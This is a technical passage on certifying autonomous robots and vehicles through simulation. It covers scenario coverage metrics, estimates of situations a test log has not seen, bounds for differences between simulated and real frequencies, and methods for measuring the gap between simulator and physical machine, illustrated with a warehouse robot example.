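Engineers use "coverage" in two senses. Tests can cover the operating domain by including every kind of situation at least once, which is needed for confidence that none has been forgotten. *SCOUT* (2025) uses the word this way, for the degree to which a dataset includes all the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in a system's operating domain. Tests can also cover real operation by including each kind of situation as often as it comes up in use, which is needed to bound the failure probability.

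A test can match real frequencies without covering every known type of situation, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 2,995 missions are sampled at random at exactly their real frequencies, and none fails. The bound of 0.001 on the failure probability is valid, but there is a 97% chance that the batch contains no example of an event that happens once in 100,000 missions. Forty hand-built scenarios, one for each known type of situation, would include that event but would not give a bound.

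### Describing the operating domain

Road-vehicle engineers describe the operating domain with a list of attributes and their permitted values. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) quotes the standard definition, which covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The international standard ISO 34503 gives a format for such descriptions, and its companion ISO 34504 lists tags for labelling scenarios. In 2025 the British Standards Institution published PAS 1883, a guide to applying ISO 34503.

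For the warehouse robot, the description might use eight parameters: the number of people nearby, their walking speed and direction, the width of the aisle, the height of the shelves, the grip of the floor, the lighting and the weight of the load. Each needs a permitted range, and some ranges depend on other parameters. For example, the manufacturer might allow a wet floor only with a light load. The coverage figures that the engineers calculate from this list don't account for anything left off it, such as reflective clothing or a second robot.

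### Grids and pairs

The obvious approach is to pick five levels of each parameter and simulate every combination. Eight parameters give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. This is feasible, since a thousand simulators running in real time could finish one mission for each combination in six and a half hours. Four more parameters would raise the number of combinations to 244 million and the time to 170 days.

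The grid also tests only the chosen levels. If the levels for walking speed include 1.0 and 1.5 m/s and the robot misjudges people who walk at 1.1 to 1.4 m/s, no run in the grid will reveal the fault. Random speeds between 0 and 2 m/s would fall in that range 15% of the time. In a fifth of the grid's runs nobody is nearby, so runs that differ only in walking speed or direction are redundant.

Pairwise testing needs far fewer runs than testing every combination, because it only requires each value of a parameter to appear at least once with each value of every other parameter. Eight parameters with five values each form 28 pairs. Each pair has 25 value combinations, which makes 700 in total, and a single mission covers 28 of them. In an example from NIST, the American standards institute, five tests cover every pair for four on-off inputs, which have 16 possible combinations. According to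 SBA Research, an Austrian research centre that tabulates such test sets, 25 tests are enough for at most six five-value parameters. Eight such parameters take a few dozen tests.

The evidence for this method comes from ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarizes studies from 1999 to 2004, in which one or two parameters caused most failures and none needed more than six. If every failure depends on at most two values, a pairwise set will trigger all of them. But it can miss a failure that occurs only with a fast walker, a wet floor and a heavy load together. A set of 40 tests can include at most 40 of the 125 combinations of those three parameters, so it misses at least two thirds of the possible three-way faults. If each of the three conditions occurs independently in 10% of missions, all three occur together in one mission in a thousand, and 2,995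 random missions would have a 95% chance of including the combination.

The assumption fits neural networks less well than ordinary software, because a network's failure may depend on a narrow range of a continuous quantity, such as the angle of the light. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must first reduce such quantities to a finite set of values. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) sensibly treats combination tests as a supplement to techniques such as uniform random testing.

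Coverage scores express these ideas as percentages. In the simplest version, from *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), *n* yes-or-no features define 2ⁿ classes, and coverage is the share of those classes that appear in the database. Three features give eight classes, so a database containing only one of them has 12.5% coverage. *WM-Cov* (2026) averages the coverage of single features and of pairs, and includes the type of failure among the features. This suits a search for failures but is awkward for certification, because a controller that never fails leaves the failure classes empty and therefore gets a lower coverage score.

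### How complete scenario databases are

Developers of automated cars often take test scenarios from databases of recorded traffic. De Gelder and colleagues measured coverage for the HighD recordings, more than 40,000 km of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as following a cruising vehicle. They also attached 18 tags for the type, position, speed and manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles.

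The tag score counts the examples of each tag in each category, up to a target number, and divides the total by the number needed for every combination to reach the target. The score was 100% with a target of ten, but some combinations fell short of a target of 100.

A separate score measures how much of the recorded driving the ten categories describe. About 75% of moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the other 25%, there was either no other vehicle or none nearby that fitted a category. Adding an eleventh category, "no leading vehicle", would raise the score to 100% without adding any new situation to the data. The recordings contain only the paths of cars and trucks, so even a perfect score can't show whether the database lacks debris on the road or a pedestrian on the hard shoulder. De Gelder and colleagues leave the completeness of the recordings themselves to future work.

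In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) tried to measure completeness. They used a neural network to sort three-second scenes from HighD into categories. They then assumed there was one more category, occurring once in 1,000 scenes, and calculated how many scenes they would need for a 95% chance of seeing every category, including this one. This is known as the coupon collector's problem.

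Earlier work with 15 artificial categories found that 2,991 scenes were needed. This nearly matches the 2,995 given by the zero-failure formula, because the imagined category was the rarest and so determined the result. Roßberg and colleagues needed 3,853 scenes with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. Their training set had 9,841 scenes, so the same recordings count as complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128. The larger figures are about what one or two categories with a single recorded example would produce, so a few such rare categories probably account for them.

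Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and staying in lane each made up about a third, so the frequencies also differ from those on the motorway. The calculation supports 95% confidence that a large enough dataset contains any single category more common than the imagined one. They conclude with the same confidence that it contains all such categories, which the calculation does not support. If 100 unknown categories each occurred once in 1,000 scenes, a dataset of 2,995 scenes would miss five of them on average.

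Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts at nine companies in six countries about testing automated vehicles for *In the Driver's Seat*. The companies take scenarios from standards, expert knowledge, real driving data and synthetic generation, but important gaps remain in how they judge whether the resulting evidence is comprehensive enough.

### Estimating what the log has missed

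A log of real missions can be used to estimate how often the robot will meet situations of a type not in the log. Suppose the manufacturer records 5,000 missions in the warehouse, sorts them by situation type, and finds 40 types that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of missions whose type has not yet appeared is 40/5,000, or 0.8%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces it to his work with Alan Turing on the German Enigma cipher. Software testers use the same reasoning to estimate unseen program behaviour.

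The estimate works because a new mission compares with the log in almost the same way as a randomly chosen logged mission compares with the other 4,999, provided that the new mission comes from the same conditions. The chance that the logged mission is the only one of its type is exactly 40 in 5,000, so the chance that a new mission is of an unseen type is about the same. At 60 missions an hour, 5,000 missions take 83 hours, or about two working weeks of day shifts, so the estimate does not extend to night work, the December rush or the annual stocktaking.

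The figure is also uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/*n*, which for 5,000 missions means a typical error of 1.1 percentage points. The error would normally be much smaller for a log with so few one-off types, but an authority may prefer a bound to an estimate. The manufacturer can get a bound by freezing the list of types, recording another 5,000 missions and counting those that fit no type on the list. If 40 do not fit, the Clopper–Pearson calculation gives an upper bound of just over 1% at 95% confidence.

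The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide situations into types. If they split every type by lighting and floor condition, the same log might contain 400 types that occur only once, and the estimate rises to 8%. It falls to zero if they use only "person nearby" and "nobody nearby". They should therefore fix the types before looking at the log, and make them fine enough that the robot behaves much the same way throughout each one.

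Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, demonstrate this effect with recordings from movement sensors. They generalize the Good–Turing question to ask what share of real use falls in types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Defining types by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well as activity raised the number of observed types from 14 to 78 and increased the poorly supported share. With an even finer division, about 95% of use fell in types with fewer than five examples. They found about the same share for diagnosis codes in 275 hospital admissions and take the agreement as evidence that the problem is general, but it may have more to do with how finely they divided both datasets. They also calculated these results from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to types that never appeared. The figures therefore leave out the unseen situations that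 Good–Turing was designed to estimate.

Pal and colleagues split a model's overall accuracy into a part for well-supported types and a part for the rest. Failures can be split the same way. If *u* is the share of missions whose type was not seen in simulation, and *p* is the failure probability in the others, the overall failure probability is at most *p* + *u*, which assumes the robot fails in every unseen type of mission. With *p* at 0.001 and *u* at 0.008, this upper bound is 0.009. The robot will probably handle most unseen types well, but the simulation provides no evidence of that.

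More simulation can't reduce *u*, the probability that a mission is of an unlisted type. To show that this probability is below one in a million, the manufacturer would have to log 3 million missions without finding a new type. A physical test to show that the failure probability is below one in a million would need just as many missions. Unlike the test, logging can start before the new controller exists, because existing forklifts and older robots can collect the data.

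### Where the frequencies come from

Logs are the natural source of scenario frequencies. If people step out from behind shelving in 50 of 5,000 logged missions, the estimate is 1% and, assuming the missions are independent, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 1.3%. Bias in the log matters more than this sampling uncertainty. *scenario.center* (2024), which describes a database of scenarios from real-world data, stresses that the database's quality depends on its input data and calls for coverage estimates that allow for biases in that data.

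Crash and incident records show which situations cause harm, but not how often the same situations end well. Suppose 12 of the 20 incidents in a warehouse's accident book began with someone stepping out, and the log shows that this happens in 1% of missions. A mission with a step-out was then about 150 times as likely to end in an incident as one without. This ratio describes the forklifts and drivers of the time, not the new robot, but testers can use it to choose which scenarios to draw more often in importance sampling. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found that studies of methods built on existing data, such as accident reconstructions, do not explicitly discuss how well the resulting scenarios cover what can happen.

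Expert lists add events that neither source contains, such as a fire evacuation, but don't give their frequencies. If a listed event never appears in a log of 5,000 independent missions, testers can still conclude with 95% confidence that it occurs in at most 0.06% of missions, and can cautiously simulate it at that rate. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that Good–Turing results concern the combined probability of all unseen events, not the probability of a particular one.

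### When the frequencies are wrong

In the shelving case, people stepped out in 1% of simulated missions and the failure probability was 0.0005. If people in the real warehouse step out in 5% of missions, and the robot still fails in 5% of those, the failure probability is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the robot has a breach about every 7 hours instead of every 33. The claimed probability would then be too low by a factor of five, even if the simulator were perfect and the statistics correct.

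This error is easy to correct if the manufacturer reports results for each type of mission separately. The overall failure probability is the average of the failure probabilities for each type, weighted by how often that type occurs, so anyone can recalculate it for new frequencies without simulating again. The previous section bounded the failure probability at 0.06 for missions with a step-out and about 0.0004 for missions without one. Together these give an overall bound of 0.001 if people step out in 1% of missions, but 0.0034 if they do so in 5%. The certificate for 0.001 therefore holds only in warehouses where step-outs occur in at most 1% of missions, which a buyer can check.

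A more general bound can be computed without the failure rate of each type. If every scenario is at most *w* times as likely in reality as in the simulation, the real failure probability is at most *w* times the simulated one, because it is the sum of the probabilities of all failing scenarios and each of these is at most *w* times its simulated value. Here *w* is 5, so the bound is 0.0025. This equals the true value because all the failures occur in the type that is five times as common in reality.

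To certify a real failure probability of 0.001 with *w* = 5, the testers must show a failure probability of 0.0002 in simulation, which takes about 15,000 clean runs instead of 2,995. A thousand simulators can finish these runs in 15 minutes. Justifying *w* = 5 is much harder, because it has to hold for every scenario, including rare ones that the log barely contains. If the simulator leaves out a situation that occurs in real operation, no finite *w* exists, and the manufacturer has to add the share of such missions separately, as with *u* above.

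Statistical distances summarize how much simulated and real frequencies differ in a single number. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of scenarios. The chi-squared distance takes the ratio of real to simulated probability for each scenario, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages it over the simulation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the logarithm of that ratio, averaged over real operation. The table applies all three to the shelving case, where the simulated failure probability *p* is 0.0005.

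| What the testers know | Bound on the real failure probability | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Real probabilities are at most *w* = 5 times the simulated ones | *wp* | 0.0025 |
| Chi-squared distance *X* = 0.16 | *p* + √(*Xp*(1 − *p*)) | 0.0095 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence *K* = 0.041 | the largest *r* for which *r* ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) ≤ *K* | 0.016 |
| Total variation distance *D* = 0.04 | *p* + *D* | 0.0405 |

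All four bounds are correct, but the total variation bound is 16 times the true value. It allows for the robot failing in every extra mission, when it actually fails in 5% of them. To support a claim of 0.001 this way, the testers would have to show that the two distributions differ by less than 0.001 in total, and few logs are large enough for that. For rare failures, a limit on the ratio is usually more useful than a distance.

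The engineers can also avoid the problem by making the simulation harsher than any warehouse they expect. If people step out in 5% of simulated missions, the resulting bound also holds in warehouses where they step out less often, as long as the robot fails more often when someone steps out than when no one does.

### People who adapt to the robot

Logs from before deployment record how people behave around forklifts and older machines. Once workers learn that the new robot always stops for them, they may step out without looking or walk closer to it. This could raise the share of step-outs from 1% to 5%, even if the original log was accurate. A more cautious controller could increase the share further, because people have more reason to cut in front of a robot that reliably gives way.

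Replaying recorded movements in the simulator does not help, because a recorded worker follows the same path whatever the robot does. Some replayed workers will walk into a robot that a real person would avoid, and none will take advantage of its caution. The simulator needs a model of how people react to the robot, but before deployment engineers have little data to check that model for this particular robot.

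Other machines also react to the robot under test. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that testing automated vehicles one at a time misses critical behaviour that emerges when several meet, and proposes searching for scenarios that make them interact. For example, two warehouse robots that both give way could block an aisle and send workers around them through a blind corner, which a log from a site with one robot would never show.

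The manufacturer has to assume a limit on how far people's behaviour will shift, and can check it only once the robot is in use. Suppose the certificate allows for step-outs in up to 2% of missions. If they occur in 80 or fewer of the first 5,000 missions after a restricted launch, the data support that limit at 95% confidence, provided the missions are independent. The check needs repeating because people may be wary of a new machine in its first week and careless by its third month.

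### What the Joint Research Centre advised

European law requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show that their tests cover the operating domain, but it sets no numerical threshold. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, published voluntary guidance on this as the second addendum to its *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025). The guidance sets out who is responsible for what and adds no requirements.

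The manufacturer chooses how to define the operating domain, justifies the choice to the approval authority, and carries out most of the tests. The authority agrees the test parameters with the manufacturer so that the tests cover the required scenarios sufficiently, and decides which tests to witness or conduct itself. The Regulation's wording suggests a larger role for the authority, which "shall define" the combinations of parameters. For conditions within the operating domain that no test includes, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to satisfy the authority that the vehicle stays safely under control.

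Ciuffo and colleagues insist most firmly that, however the manufacturer defines the domain, its evidence must show that the vehicle meets the requirements in the places where it will drive. Adding a new place means amending the approval and possibly running more tests. Once the authority has approved a place, no further verification tests should be needed there. The manufacturer must also provide evidence that the vehicle obeys the traffic rules of every member state in its domain, although the authority does not have to test in each one.

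The Regulation mentions minimum coverage thresholds as one possible way to assess test results, but neither it nor the addendum sets any. The Regulation also calls on manufacturers to show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The overall comparison depends on how often each scenario occurs, and the addendum has no method for estimating this.

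In April 2026 the Commission proposed guidance on coverage for the draft United Nations regulation on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposal lists four things to examine together: the operating environment, the vehicle's driving abilities, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. In a footnote, the Commission acknowledges that none of the four can robustly document coverage alone. Another April proposal from the Commission, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, covers tests of how a vehicle falls back to a safe state. It encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they chose and how many, and removes an earlier reference to statistical methods for assessing sample size.

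## Whether results in the simulator hold for the physical machine

Even if the simulated missions match real operation in kind and frequency, the physical robot may behave differently from the simulated one in the same mission. A failure bound from simulation applies to the physical robot only if someone has also bounded this difference, which requires physical runs or an assumption that replaces them.

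### Where the gap comes from

In the simulator, the warehouse robot brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 0.36 m to stop from 1.2 m/s. If dust on the floor weakens the braking to 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 0.48 m. In a mission where the simulated robot came within 0.62 m of a worker, which is 0.12 m more than the required distance, the longer stop uses up the whole margin. If the physical robot also has a 0.1-second delay between the camera and the brakes that the simulator leaves out, it travels another 0.12 m before stopping.

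Contact is harder to simulate than braking because tiny differences can change the outcome. A wheel that meets the edge of a pallet at one angle climbs it, but at a slightly different angle it slides along the side. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) names inaccurate contact physics and friction as sources of the gap between simulation and reality for robot arms, along with lighting and textures that look different in the controller's camera images. It also notes that repeated physical trials from the same starting position can end differently, so even a perfect simulator could not reproduce every run.

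How a simulator models sensors can matter as much as how it models mechanics. The six racing controllers from the risk study looked safe or unsafe in simulation depending only on the sensor model.

Simulated people are especially hard to validate. A recording of a real worker's movements doesn't react to the robot, so the simulator needs a model of human behaviour. Testers cannot check that model run by run and can only compare how often real and simulated workers step back, stop or speed up.

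### Three definitions

Engineers can measure the gap per time step, per run or between distributions. To measure it per time step, they put the robot and the simulator in the same state, give both the same command and compare the states one step later. To measure it per run, they pair a physical run with a simulated run of the same scenario and compare their robustness scores. To measure it between distributions, they run a batch of physical runs and a separate batch of simulated runs, then compare how often each score occurs. The last column of the table gives the physical evidence needed to keep the gap's contribution at or below 0.001 per warehouse mission at 95% confidence.

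| Gap | What the guarantee covers | Physical evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Per time step | The next state lies close to the predicted one, with a stated probability | About 1.8 million one-step comparisons, or 50 hours |
| Per run | The physical score is at most ε below the simulated one, with a stated probability | 2,995 paired runs, or 50 hours |
| Between distributions | The physical failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α | At least 1.5 million missions, or 2.9 years, if testers compare the whole distribution of scores |

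Measuring the gap over single steps instead of whole missions does not save robot time. A mission has 600 steps, so the probability of a large gap at each step can be at most 0.001/600, and bounding a probability that small takes 600 times as many comparisons. Small errors can also accumulate. If every step adds an error of 1 mm in the same direction and the controller does not correct it, the robot ends the mission 0.6 m from its simulated position.

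The gap per run already includes accumulated errors and the controller's corrections. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, the Segway paper, uses this kind of gap. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), a later paper on walking robots, also measures the gap through the score for a specification, and distinguishes between environments by the size of their gaps. A gap measured on a clean floor may therefore not hold on a dusty one.

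Comparing the distributions of simulated and physical results doesn't require matching each simulated run to a physical one, so the simulator can be wrong about individual missions as long as its overall failure rate is right. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) defines α as a limit on how far the share of good scores in simulation can exceed the share in reality, for any threshold that defines a good score. The physical failure probability is then at most the simulated one plus α. With 2,995 simulated runs, no failures and α = 0.01, the bound is 0.011.

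Vincent and colleagues treat α as a tolerance for the engineer to choose and acknowledge that choosing it may be difficult. Their experiments change the noise in a simulated robot's starting state and involve no physical machine.

Ignoring α can make the stated confidence far too high. Suppose the robot fails in 1 of every 10,000 simulated missions but in 20 of every 10,000 real ones. A 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound computed from 2,995 simulated runs would then fall below the real failure probability about 96% of the time.

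### Adding the two probabilities

The gap per run leads to a simple bound on physical failures. Let *s* be the simulated score of a scenario and *r* the physical score, so that the robot breaks its rule when *r* is zero or less. Choose any tolerance ε. If *s* is above ε and the physical score is at most ε lower, then *r* is above zero and the robot obeys the rule. Every physical failure must therefore come with a simulated score of ε or less, or with a gap *s* − *r* above ε. This gives

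P(*r* ≤ 0) ≤ P(*s* ≤ ε) + P(*s* − *r* > ε).

The inequality holds however simulated scores and gaps are related. Only optimistic errors matter, because a simulator that makes the robot look worse than it is won't cause an unsafe robot to be certified.

For the warehouse robot's distance formula, suppose the manufacturer makes 59 paired runs in scenarios drawn from the scenario distribution, and the largest gap is 0.15 m. By the zero-failure formula, the chance of a larger gap is at most 5% with 95% confidence. The manufacturer sets ε to 0.15 m and simulates 2,995 new missions. The mission with a margin of 0.12 m no longer counts as a pass, because a gap of 0.15 m would turn it into a breach. If all 2,995 missions score above 0.15 m, P(*s* ≤ ε) is at most 0.001, and the bound on the physical robot's probability of a breach is 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051.

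Each of the two terms has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the sum holds with only 90% confidence. Getting the same bound with 95% confidence requires 72 paired runs and 3,688 simulated runs.

This bound is no better than one computed without the simulator. If the robot obeyed the rule in all 59 physical runs, those runs alone would show that it fails in at most 5% of missions. The simulations did not lower the bound because nearly all of it comes from the gap term, which more simulated missions cannot reduce.

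With more paired runs, the manufacturer can reach a total of 0.001 at 95% confidence, but this takes more physical runs than testing the robot directly. For example, the manufacturer could bound the gap term at 0.0009 with a 4% chance of error and the simulated term at 0.0001 with a 1% chance. This takes 3,575 paired runs and 46,050 simulated ones, while a direct test takes 2,995 physical runs. The largest of 3,575 gaps will also probably be larger than the largest of 59, which raises ε and makes the simulated missions harder to pass.

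A smaller tolerance lets more simulated missions pass, but gaps are more likely to exceed it. Suppose the manufacturer fixes ε at 0.10 m in advance, and one of the 59 gaps exceeds it. The mission with a margin of 0.12 m passes again, but the bound on the gap term rises from 5% to about 8%.

Paired runs can at least be safer than direct tests. If the gap comes from braking and steering, the physical robot can drive through an empty hall while its computer receives data about simulated workers, much as Feng and colleagues surrounded a real car with simulated traffic. Measuring gaps in how the cameras detect people would still require dummies or volunteers.

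### Assumptions that buy more

To claim a low failure probability from few physical runs, a manufacturer has to assume something about the gaps nobody has measured.

One option is to assume a hard limit. If the manufacturer can show that the robot brakes at 1.2 m/s² or more on every permitted floor, it stops from 1.2 m/s within 0.60 m, which is 0.24 m more than in the simulator. Requiring a simulated margin above 0.24 m then removes braking from the gap term. A few dozen brake tests on the worst permitted floor and knowledge of the tyres could support this limit. The limit doesn't cover causes that nobody considered, such as a frozen camera.

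Assuming a shape for the distribution of gaps is riskier. If gaps follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 m, only about one in 1,000 exceeds 0.15 m, and 59 runs are enough to estimate the standard deviation reasonably well. But suppose the camera freezes in one mission in 100 and causes a gap of 1 m. There is a 55% chance that none of the 59 runs includes a freeze. The data would then look normal, and the estimate would be far too low.

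When the dynamics are smooth, engineers can reason from tested scenarios to nearby ones. If the gap changes by at most 0.02 m when a worker's walking speed changes by 0.1 m/s, then the gap at 1.1 m/s is within 0.02 m of the gap measured in a physical test at 1.0 m/s. This reasoning works for braking on an even floor, but not for contact or for a controller that switches abruptly between manoeuvres.

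The most valuable assumption for a manufacturer is that the gap between simulator and robot stays the same when the controller changes. If it does, the 3,575 paired runs take 60 hours of robot time once and later versions need only simulation, whereas testing ten versions directly would take 500 hours. The assumption is plausible when an update changes route planning but not speeds or braking. It is doubtful for a controller trained in the same simulator, because training rewards whatever works there. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the new version may learn to brake later than the old one, and the old paired runs include no braking that late.

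### Measured gaps and gap functions

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap per time step on a quadruped and on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. In their model, each robot is a point that has a heading and can move forward and turn. For the wheeled robots, they repeatedly drove a robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its state 0.033 seconds later with the model's prediction. The largest of 600 differences was 0.198. With 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of steps drawn in the same way have a smaller gap.

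The figure of 0.198 combines metres of position with radians of heading. Most of it must be heading or measurement error, because the robot would have to travel at 6 m/s to cover 0.198 m in 0.033 seconds, and its commanded speed never exceeds 0.2 m/s.

They then added a random disturbance of up to that size to every simulated step and tried at least ten sets of controllers, without taking new physical measurements. They stopped when a controller had, with 95% confidence, at least a 99% chance of completing a simulated scenario safely. On the real machines, it succeeded in all 40 randomized tests with the wheeled robots and all ten with the quadruped. If those tests were independent draws from the intended scenarios, then with 95% confidence the physical failure probability is at most about 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the quadruped.

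The 99% figure does not carry over to the real robots. A scenario lasted up to 200 steps, and if 0.5% of steps independently have a larger gap, 63% of 200-step runs contain at least one such step. Random disturbances also tend to cancel out, whereas a wheel that pulls left does so at every step. Akella and colleagues claim only that a controller with a high chance of behaving safely in the disturbed simulator should likely do so on hardware.

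If the model is accurate in most states and poor in a few, a single limit on the gap must cover the worst states and so overstates the gap in the rest. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a neural network to give an upper limit on the gap for each state and command. To cover states between the sampled ones, they assume that the gap changes smoothly and add an allowance for the distance to the nearest sample. For a wheeled robot that can move in any direction, the trained limit was at most 0.11 m at the sampled points along one axis. The allowance for the network's own steepness added another 0.17 m. They estimated the smoothness of the true gap from data, so the guarantee fails if the gap is steeper somewhere than estimated.

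In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller built on their group's earlier gap function, which assumed that the simulator always responds to a command in the same way. They ran the test in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, with random effects included. The controller had to steer a small robot called a TurtleBot around obstacles, and it collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

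Sangeerth and colleagues' new gap function limits the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average response. A controller built on it had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and they state a 95.95% guarantee for the expected path. A guarantee about the average does not cover individual runs. If half the runs drift 0.3 m left and half drift 0.3 m right, the average path runs down the middle of the aisle even though every robot hits a shelf. The 1,000 collision-free runs are better evidence about individual runs, and they bound the collision probability in Gazebo at 0.3% from the starting point tested.

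Both gap functions compare a set of equations with a simulator, and neither paper reports measurements from a physical robot. Certification also requires comparing the simulator with the robot, which is harder. If Gazebo gives the TurtleBot too much grip, the gap function is wrong by the same amount. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely approximates reality and leave measurement with real-world data to future work.

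### Conformance testing

Comparing two runs moment by moment can exaggerate a harmless delay. If the simulated and physical robots both brake at 2 m/s², but the physical one starts 0.1 seconds later, their speeds differ by 0.2 m/s while both are braking. In 2014 Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos proposed a measure with separate tolerances for values and timing. Two runs conform if every recorded state in either run has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most ε and occurs at most τ earlier or later.

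Engineers use conformance to calculate how much to tighten a formula in the simulator so that the original holds on the physical robot. For example, the tolerances might be 0.1 m for distance, 0.02 m/s for speed and 0.1 seconds for timing. To satisfy the tightened speed formula, the simulated robot must then drop below 0.28 m/s, instead of 0.3, between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds after anyone comes within 2.1 m. Each end of the time window moves inward by 0.2 seconds because the approach and the braking can each shift by 0.1.

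In conformance testing, engineers run the simulator and the machine on the same inputs and search for the largest difference. In a related approach, Roehm, Althoff and colleagues give the model a range of possible responses and check that every measured run stays inside it. If the machine always stays inside that range, a safety proof for the model also holds for the machine. Tests can show that the machine leaves the range, but they can't prove that it never will. As with falsification, a search that finds no violation doesn't give the probability of one, so engineers who want that probability have to draw the paired runs at random.

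Conformal prediction also works on paired runs. After 59 pairs, the chance that the next gap exceeds all previous ones is at most 1 in 60, or 1.7%. This is lower than the 5% bound, but it is an average over possible batches, so the 5% bound remains the better guide for an approval.

In 2023 Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues adapted conformal prediction to cases where real runs come from a different distribution than the simulated ones. Their method requires a known limit on the distance between the two distributions and uses it to set a more cautious threshold. With total variation as the distance and a limit of 0.01, a real mission scores below all 999 simulated ones with probability at most 0.011, compared with at most 0.001 if the distributions were identical. As with α in the work of Vincent and colleagues, someone has to justify the limit with physical data.

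### Combining many simulated runs with a few physical ones

A simulator can also help testers estimate average performance on the physical machine. Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 90 of 100 physical trials and in 95 simulated trials of the same scenarios. In 10,000 further simulated trials, it succeeds 94% of the time. Because the simulated success rate was five points too high in the matched trials, the testers subtract five points from 94% and estimate 89%. If simulated and physical results are closely correlated across scenarios, this estimate is more precise than the 90% from the physical trials alone.

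Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, calculate the gain when testers weight the simulated results as well as possible. Let ρ be the correlation between paired results, *n* the number of paired runs and *k* the number of additional simulated runs. The variance of the estimate, relative to using the *n* physical runs alone, is

1 − ρ²*k*/(*n* + *k*).

As the number of additional simulated runs grows, the variance of the combined estimate approaches 1 − ρ² times the variance from physical runs alone, where ρ is the correlation between paired simulated and physical results. A correlation of 0.8 gives a factor of 0.36, so 36 paired runs are as informative as 100 physical runs alone. With ten additional simulated runs for each paired one, 42 paired runs are needed.

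The gain depends on the correlation between simulated and physical results. For a car's closest distance to other vehicles at intersections, the correlation was 0.995. With 781 additional simulated runs, 138 paired runs gave the same precision as 807 physical runs alone. For a walking robot's speed error, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance hardly changed. Luo and colleagues then trained a network on some of the paired runs to predict the physical result from the simulated one, and say that matching the outcome without simulation would have taken 38% more physical tests. But the variance fell by only 6%, equivalent to about 6% more tests, because the paired runs used for training could not also count towards the estimate. *X4Val* (2026) uses a learned predictor to avoid one-to-one pairing.

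Badithela and colleagues use a similar estimate in SureSim, whose interval is valid for any number of runs. They tested two controllers on a robot arm that picks up and places about 120 different objects, with 60 paired objects or placements per calculation. SureSim saved over 25% of the physical trials when the correlation was 0.72 and over 20% when it was 0.59. The savings would be 48% and 34% under the variance formula. Part of the difference arises because keeping the interval valid with few runs requires more physical trials. The *Sim2Val* interval relies on a variance estimated from the data. In simulated checks by Badithela and colleagues, it contained the true value less often as they added simulated runs.

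In their third case, the correlation depended heavily on one of the four starting positions. When they dropped that position, the correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The position was hard both in simulation and in reality, so much of the earlier agreement came from the contrast between it and the other three. Similarly, a warehouse simulator could correctly show that blind corners are harder than open aisles without predicting which missions at a blind corner will fail.

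These methods estimate averages, and an average closest distance of about 10 m is little guide to how often a car comes within half a metre. Luo and colleagues list rare, severe outcomes as a subject for further work. Testers could apply the formula to pass-or-fail results, but they would still need many runs. Estimating a failure probability of 0.001 with a standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 physical missions, or 36,000 if each is paired with a simulated one and the results have a correlation of 0.8. For that correlation, the simulator must predict about four in five physical failures, mission by mission, with no more false alarms than misses.

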